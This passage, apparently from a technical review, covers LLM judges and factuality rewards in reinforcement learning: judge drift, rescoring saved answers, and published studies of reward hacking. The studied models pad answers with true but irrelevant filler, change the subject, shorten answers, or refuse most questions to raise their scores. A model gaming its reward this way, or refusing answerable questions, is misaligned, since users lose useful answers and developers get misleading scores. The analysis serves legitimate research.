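Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their judgments of answers saved from training with labels from three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four set-ups, yet training on ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four set-ups, but training on them produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

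Part of this mismatch comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. A rating earns partial credit according to its distance from the average of the stronger models' ratings:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{|s_i-\bar{s}_i|}{10}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, $s_i$ is one of the judge's ratings, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the reference. The accuracies of the two formats are therefore on different scales.

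Accuracy might also fail to predict training results because GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average. Suppose a judge rates every criterion exactly two points too high. Its accuracy is only 80%, but with a fixed rubric, subtracting the average cancels the error, so the judge trains the policy as well as a perfect one would. Another judge might be off by only one point on average, with an accuracy of 90%, but overrate some answers in a group and underrate others. This judge could train the policy worse despite its higher accuracy. A more relevant test for GRPO is whether the judge ranks answers to the same question correctly, especially when they all come from the policy it will be used to train.

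The labels come from language models, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. A follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter policy gave similar results, with ratings doing better on three of four test sets, but the reported scores come only from the best checkpoint for each test.

### When the average score moves during training

Developers usually track a training run by plotting the average score. A rise or fall in that average is ambiguous, because either the answers or the judge may have changed.

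In the garment experiments, Ikezogwo and colleagues also trained a policy on rubrics that the judge wrote itself. The reward peaked around step 40 and was falling by step 60, and over that period the share of rubric items that images failed rose from 3% to 15%. The images may have become worse. But the judge wrote a new rubric for each task, so the items may also have become harder, or the judge may have applied them more strictly.

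The images probably did get worse between steps 40 and 60. GPT-5, which took no part in the training, counted an average of 5.06 errors per image at step 40 and 5.60 at step 60, on what appears to be the same half of the benchmark. Images failed only 3% of rubric items at a point when GPT-5 was still finding about five errors in each, so the rubric couldn't do much to separate good images from better ones.

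A run in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) declined much further. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric, software for scoring text with rubrics, to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions. The judge was a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. The run made five passes through 321 training prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria.

| Pass through the prompts | Average training score | Average length in tokens |
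|---|---|---|
| First | 0.774 | 1,158 |
| Third | 0.825 | 782 |
| Fourth | 0.793 | – |
| Fifth | 0.698 | 1,452 |

The judge that supplied the training reward also scored the policy on 81 separate prompts. The policy's score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45, well below where it started.

The measured divergence from the original model stayed below 0.003 throughout, so the penalty for straying from that model would have given no warning of the decline. The share of answers in the correct format didn't change much either. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choice of words is, fell from 1.0 to 0.3. *ArenaRL* predicts that noise will dominate when answers are less varied. That could explain the decline, but the experiment didn't measure the judge's noise, and overtraining on 321 prompts could have the same effect.

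A change in the judge is a less likely explanation. The provider would have had to alter the judge model during a run of 50 steps, and the sharp change in answer length shows that the policy itself was changing. Still, the scores can't rule it out, because the separate test used the same prompts each time but the policy wrote new answers to them. Both the answers and the judge could therefore have changed between two points on the curve.

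Rao and Callison-Burch also checked whether the gain at step 25 depended on the judge. They had the original model and the step-25 model write new answers to the 81 prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini graded them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the original gain may have been luck, since they picked the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints. As they acknowledge, the check changed both the judge and the answers, so it can't show whether Gemini had scored the trained model too high. They could have separated the two effects by having GPT-5.4-mini grade the saved answers that Gemini had graded.

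### Scoring the same answers again

Rescoring a fixed set of answers can reveal drift during training, just as it revealed differences between judge versions in Sunkavalli's simulations. The developer saves some answers at the start and has the judge score them again later. Let $S(J,A)$ be the average score that judge $J$ gives to a set of answers $A$. At the start, judge $J_0$ scores answers $A_0$. Later, the possibly changed judge $J_1$ scores the policy's new answers $A_1$. The change in the average score has two parts:

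$$S(J_1,A_1)-S(J_0,A_0)=\underbrace{S(J_1,A_0)-S(J_0,A_0)}_{\text{change in the judge}}+\underbrace{S(J_1,A_1)-S(J_1,A_0)}_{\text{change in the answers}}$$

An ordinary training curve shows only the original judge's scores for the old answers and the current judge's scores for the new ones. Separating changes in the judge from changes in the policy also requires $S(J_1,A_0)$, the current judge's score for the old answers, which means scoring them again. Suppose the average rises from 0.75 to 0.83 during training, and the old answers, which used to average 0.75, now average 0.80. The judge now scores the same answers 0.05 higher, so only 0.03 of the 0.08 increase comes from the policy.

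This test is cheap. If the judge's score for one answer varies by 0.045 between runs, the difference between two averages over the same 100 answers has a standard error of

$$0.045\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}\approx 0.006$$

so a shift of 0.02 would stand out clearly. The test is so sensitive because the answers are identical both times, and differences in their quality cancel.

The saved answers should vary in length and quality, and some should come from later in training. A test made of short reports would miss a judge that has become stricter only about long ones. If a new version of the judge scores every answer 0.05 higher, GRPO's advantages stay the same and only the training curve is misleading. A change that raises only the scores of longer answers matters more because it alters what the policy learns. Comparing the order of the saved answers within each question, as well as their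 average score, would reveal that kind of change.

The same applies when a developer revises the rubric during training. The scores before and after the revision are comparable only if someone scores the same answers with both rubrics.

The test can't detect when a policy has learned a style that the judge overrates. If the judge hasn't changed, it will give the old answers the same scores as before, and the formula will count the whole increase as a change in the answers. Finding out whether the answers improved requires judging the new ones another way, such as by having experts read them or checking them against sources.

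## How does a model learn to exploit a factuality score?

A factuality score rises when a model makes fewer false statements. It can also rise when the model says very little, refuses to answer, or adds true statements that nobody asked for. Training makes any behavior that raises the score more common, and these three are easier than getting more facts right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

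### Why Meta's researchers rejected a plain judge

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims in the long answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They ruled out using a judge that rates the whole answer, arguing that even the best language models hallucinate and can't reliably tell whether a long text is true.

A separate experiment supports them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen3-8B on a judge's ratings, and the share of unsupported claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

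The Meta team instead used VeriScore, which checks each claim with a web search. They ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. But rewarding only the share of supported claims encourages the model to give short, safe answers.

If the reward also counts supported claims, a model can exploit it in a different way, by adding correct facts about a related topic. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

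### A reward with three parts

Their reward therefore combines precision, detail and relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term adds $\mu$ if the original model, from before training, prefers the new answer to its own. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

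Suppose that $\lambda=0.1$, and leave out the relevance term for now:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision term | Detail term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 10 | 0.909 | 0.240 | 1.149 |
| Detailed | 45 of 50 | 0.882 | 0.383 | 1.265 |
| Detailed, plus 20 true but irrelevant claims | 65 of 70 | 0.915 | 0.419 | 1.334 |

The short answer has higher precision, but the detail term gives the detailed answer a higher total score. Padding raises both the precision and detail terms, so only the relevance term can discourage it. With $\mu=0.1$, the unpadded detailed answer scores 1.365 if the judge prefers it to the reference. If padding makes the answer lose that comparison, its score falls to 1.334.

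This protection has a limit, because the loss is fixed at 0.1 while the gain from padding keeps growing. With 33 or more irrelevant claims, the padded answer gets a higher reward even after losing the bonus. If the unpadded answer would have lost the comparison too, padding increases the reward from the first irrelevant claim. Without the detail term ($\lambda=0$), about 290 irrelevant claims would be needed to make up for the lost bonus.

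### What each part did

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
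| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main results come from the version that used the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term. Its rate of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims.

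The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers to be the worst. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 brought the problem back even with the relevance term in the reward.

Rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed, although the paper warns that it could. The reason may be the 1 added to the denominator of the precision term. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with 10 true claims out of 10 scores 0.909 and one with 50 out of 50 scores 0.980. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the term therefore favours longer answers when precision is equal.

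The 23% gain in detail is somewhat uncertain, because the original model's figures for the six benchmarks average 24.1 supported claims, not 23.5, which would make the gain about 20%. The gain also varies widely between benchmarks. The number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, but hardly changed on two other benchmarks. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model more often, so some of the extra claims there may be irrelevant.

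The paper counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, including true claims that the search failed to confirm. Nobody checked the results by hand, because the researchers considered this too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer. They ran VeriScore with different models in training and testing, which reduces the risk that the policy learned one model's quirks. But VeriScore does not measure relevance, whichever model runs it.

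### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published factuality methods, including Meta's, on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had used. They had a language model mark whether each claim was relevant to the question, and they called supported but irrelevant claims filler. For every method that still produced long answers, 36% to 46% of 490 biographies contained filler.

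One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model trained with Meta's reward responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An average biography from that method has about 25 claims, 10 of them supported, so it scores 10/26, or 0.38. The full relevance bonus would raise that only to 0.48. When the model has little information about a person, changing the subject therefore scores almost twice as high as trying to answer.

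The Suarez answer comes from a training run without the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the full reward, and the results hardly changed. Answers with more filler still received higher rewards.

However, the experiment doesn't show that training caused the filler. After training with Meta's reward, the average number of filler claims fell from 1.4 to 1.1 in biographies and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 in answers to general factual questions. The reward clearly favors filler, but the model learned little or nothing about exploiting this in this run.

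The next table shows F1@K, which combines the share of supported claims with their number, before and after irrelevant claims stop counting as supported.

| Questions | Claims that count | Original model | Meta's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | All supported | 0.370 | 0.383 |
| Biographies | Supported and relevant | 0.325 | 0.342 |
| General | All supported | 0.615 | 0.626 |
| General | Supported and relevant | 0.500 | 0.489 |

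Only the 0.017 gain on relevant claims in biographies is statistically significant, and it stops being significant when the target number of claims, $K$, rises from 20 to 23.

This run is a weak test of Meta's method. It had 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during training, so the results can't show that the full method fails or how far a longer run would exploit the reward.

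The relevance filter is also too strict. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand and agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The comparison between models also depends on the source of evidence. The model trained with Meta's reward scored slightly below the original model when the team checked the biographies against web search results, but significantly above it when they used Wikipedia.

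### Refusing to answer

A reward that pays for honest refusals can make refusal the best policy. KnowRL, another of the five methods, trains on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model is right with probability $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

which is less than 1 whenever $p<2/3$. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore earns more by refusing.

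In four of the five KnowRL runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. The fifth run followed the published recipe, which begins with supervised training on worked examples, and its refusal rate stayed at about 0.2%. Supervised training alone didn't prevent the problem, since the model still collapsed into refusing when the learning rate was ten times higher.

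The published KnowRL model shows how refusals can improve a reported score. On 500 short factual questions, it refused to answer 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35) because the measure ignores refusals.

FAITH, also among the five, shows the same problem with brevity. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three and contained only 0.4 supported claims. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims of any method but the lowest F1@K. The shortening came from supervised training on short answers before reinforcement learning began, not from a reward, but a reward based only on precision would have favoured it.

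### One error and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a score of 1 if a checking model finds nothing in the answer that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checking model reads the whole answer at once, along with excerpts from web pages the researchers saved in advance.

Padding an answer with true sentences can't raise this reward, because an answer without errors still scores 1 and an answer with errors still scores 0. But each added sentence could introduce an error, so the reward favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with 50 claims earns it only 8% of the time.

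The main protection against ever shorter answers is the penalty for diverging from the original model. The researchers found that with a penalty weight of 0.001, a model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and that raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The safe weight seems to depend on the model, since they trained Qwen3-8B successfully with 0.001.

The table compares three rewards for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model judges the overall quality of chat answers.

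| Training reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 |

With the binary reward, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model left out were mostly false.

The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to lack the relevance term in Meta's full version, so it probably looks worse than the full version would. Chen, Asai and colleagues also report that they stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, including AlpacaEval. This partly explains why the loss with the binary reward was small. The model trained on VeriScore lost 23%, so the rule can't have worked the same way for it.

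Refusals still earn the full reward. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA, mostly ones it would have got wrong. In a long report, the same incentive could lead a model to leave out a difficult but necessary section.

An invented detail also earns the full reward if the documents don't mention it. Many invented details could be rewarded this way, because Song and colleagues found that search results rarely contradict the claims they fail to support. But the share of unsupported claims fell sharply during training, so the model evidently didn't exploit this much.

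Both the all-or-nothing score and the single check of the whole answer seem to matter. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for the share of its claims that nothing contradicted, it drifted towards statements that were correct but less relevant.

### Rewarding the points an answer should cover

None of these rewards specifies what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models list the points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merge the lists. Required points earn up to 0.8. Optional points earn the remaining 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required one. With this coverage score $C$, their combined reward is

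$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference}]$$

where $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise.

They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentences, then the average coverage.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 8B |
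|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4%, 0.459 | 20.6%, 0.364 |
| $G$ only | 41.2%, 0.334 | 51.2%, 0.163 |
| $G$ plus detail and relevance | 30.8%, 0.418 | 49.6%, 0.223 |
| $C$ only | 9.7%, 0.546 | 14.9%, 0.528 |
| Combined | 27.3%, 0.499 | 38.2%, 0.461 |

When the reward was only $G$, the Llama model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. When the reward was only $C$, the models covered more points but made more unsupported claims. Models trained on the combined reward did better than the original models in both respects.

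The fall in Qwen's coverage under $G$ alone is less certain than it looks. About 70% of it comes from one of the four test sets, biographies written without a reference text. The original model scored 0.39 on that set, which looks out of line because every trained version scored below 0.05, even the one trained only on coverage. Llama's coverage fell on all four sets, so it is better evidence that rewarding only $G$ makes answers less complete.

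The row with detail and relevance adapts Meta's reward, but it uses the all-or-nothing $G$ and switches on the detail term, so it doesn't test Meta's main model.

The combined reward can still favour an evasive answer. A fully supported answer that covers none of the listed points earns 0.5. An answer that covers all of them but has one unsupported sentence earns at most 0.5, and it reaches that score only if it also beats the reference.

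Once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, adding more unsupported sentences doesn't reduce $G$ any further. After training with the combined reward, 73% of Qwen's answers still had at least one. This gives a model that can't avoid unsupported sentences entirely an incentive to mention as many points as possible, true or not. The coverage check tests whether the answer covers a point, so a false statement about that point might count. Qwen's answers grew from 16.0 claims to 24.9, though they would also have grown if they had simply become more complete.

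### Teaching a model to leave out what it doubts

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, doesn't give the model a reward to maximise.

To produce training examples, a model reasons and answers as usual, and VeriScore checks the claims in each step. A step is labeled reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. The model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. Smaller models also learn to match the predictions of a larger model trained this way.

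The model isn't searching for higher-scoring answers, so it has less opportunity to discover an exploit. On five benchmarks, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K from 61.5 to 71.8 out of 100. Training with the VeriScore reward gave 68.0, and training with the binary reward gave 68.1. A method that taught the model to refuse when unsure scored 24.2.

Much of the gain comes from imitating the filtered answers, since the model still averaged 67.8 without the reliability labels. But the labels do affect what the model writes. Answers became longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they made the opposite change.

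After training, the Qwen3 models wrote answers that were 56% to 63% shorter. F1@K can't show whether readers lost anything useful, because it ignores which facts an answer contains. The researchers also had answers to chatbot questions compared on fluency, coherence and accuracy, but not on completeness.

VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main test scores, and it doesn't check relevance. If the model's reasoning about Diego Suarez included a step with only true statements about garden designers in general, that step would count as reliable, and GPT-5 would have no instruction to remove it from the answer.
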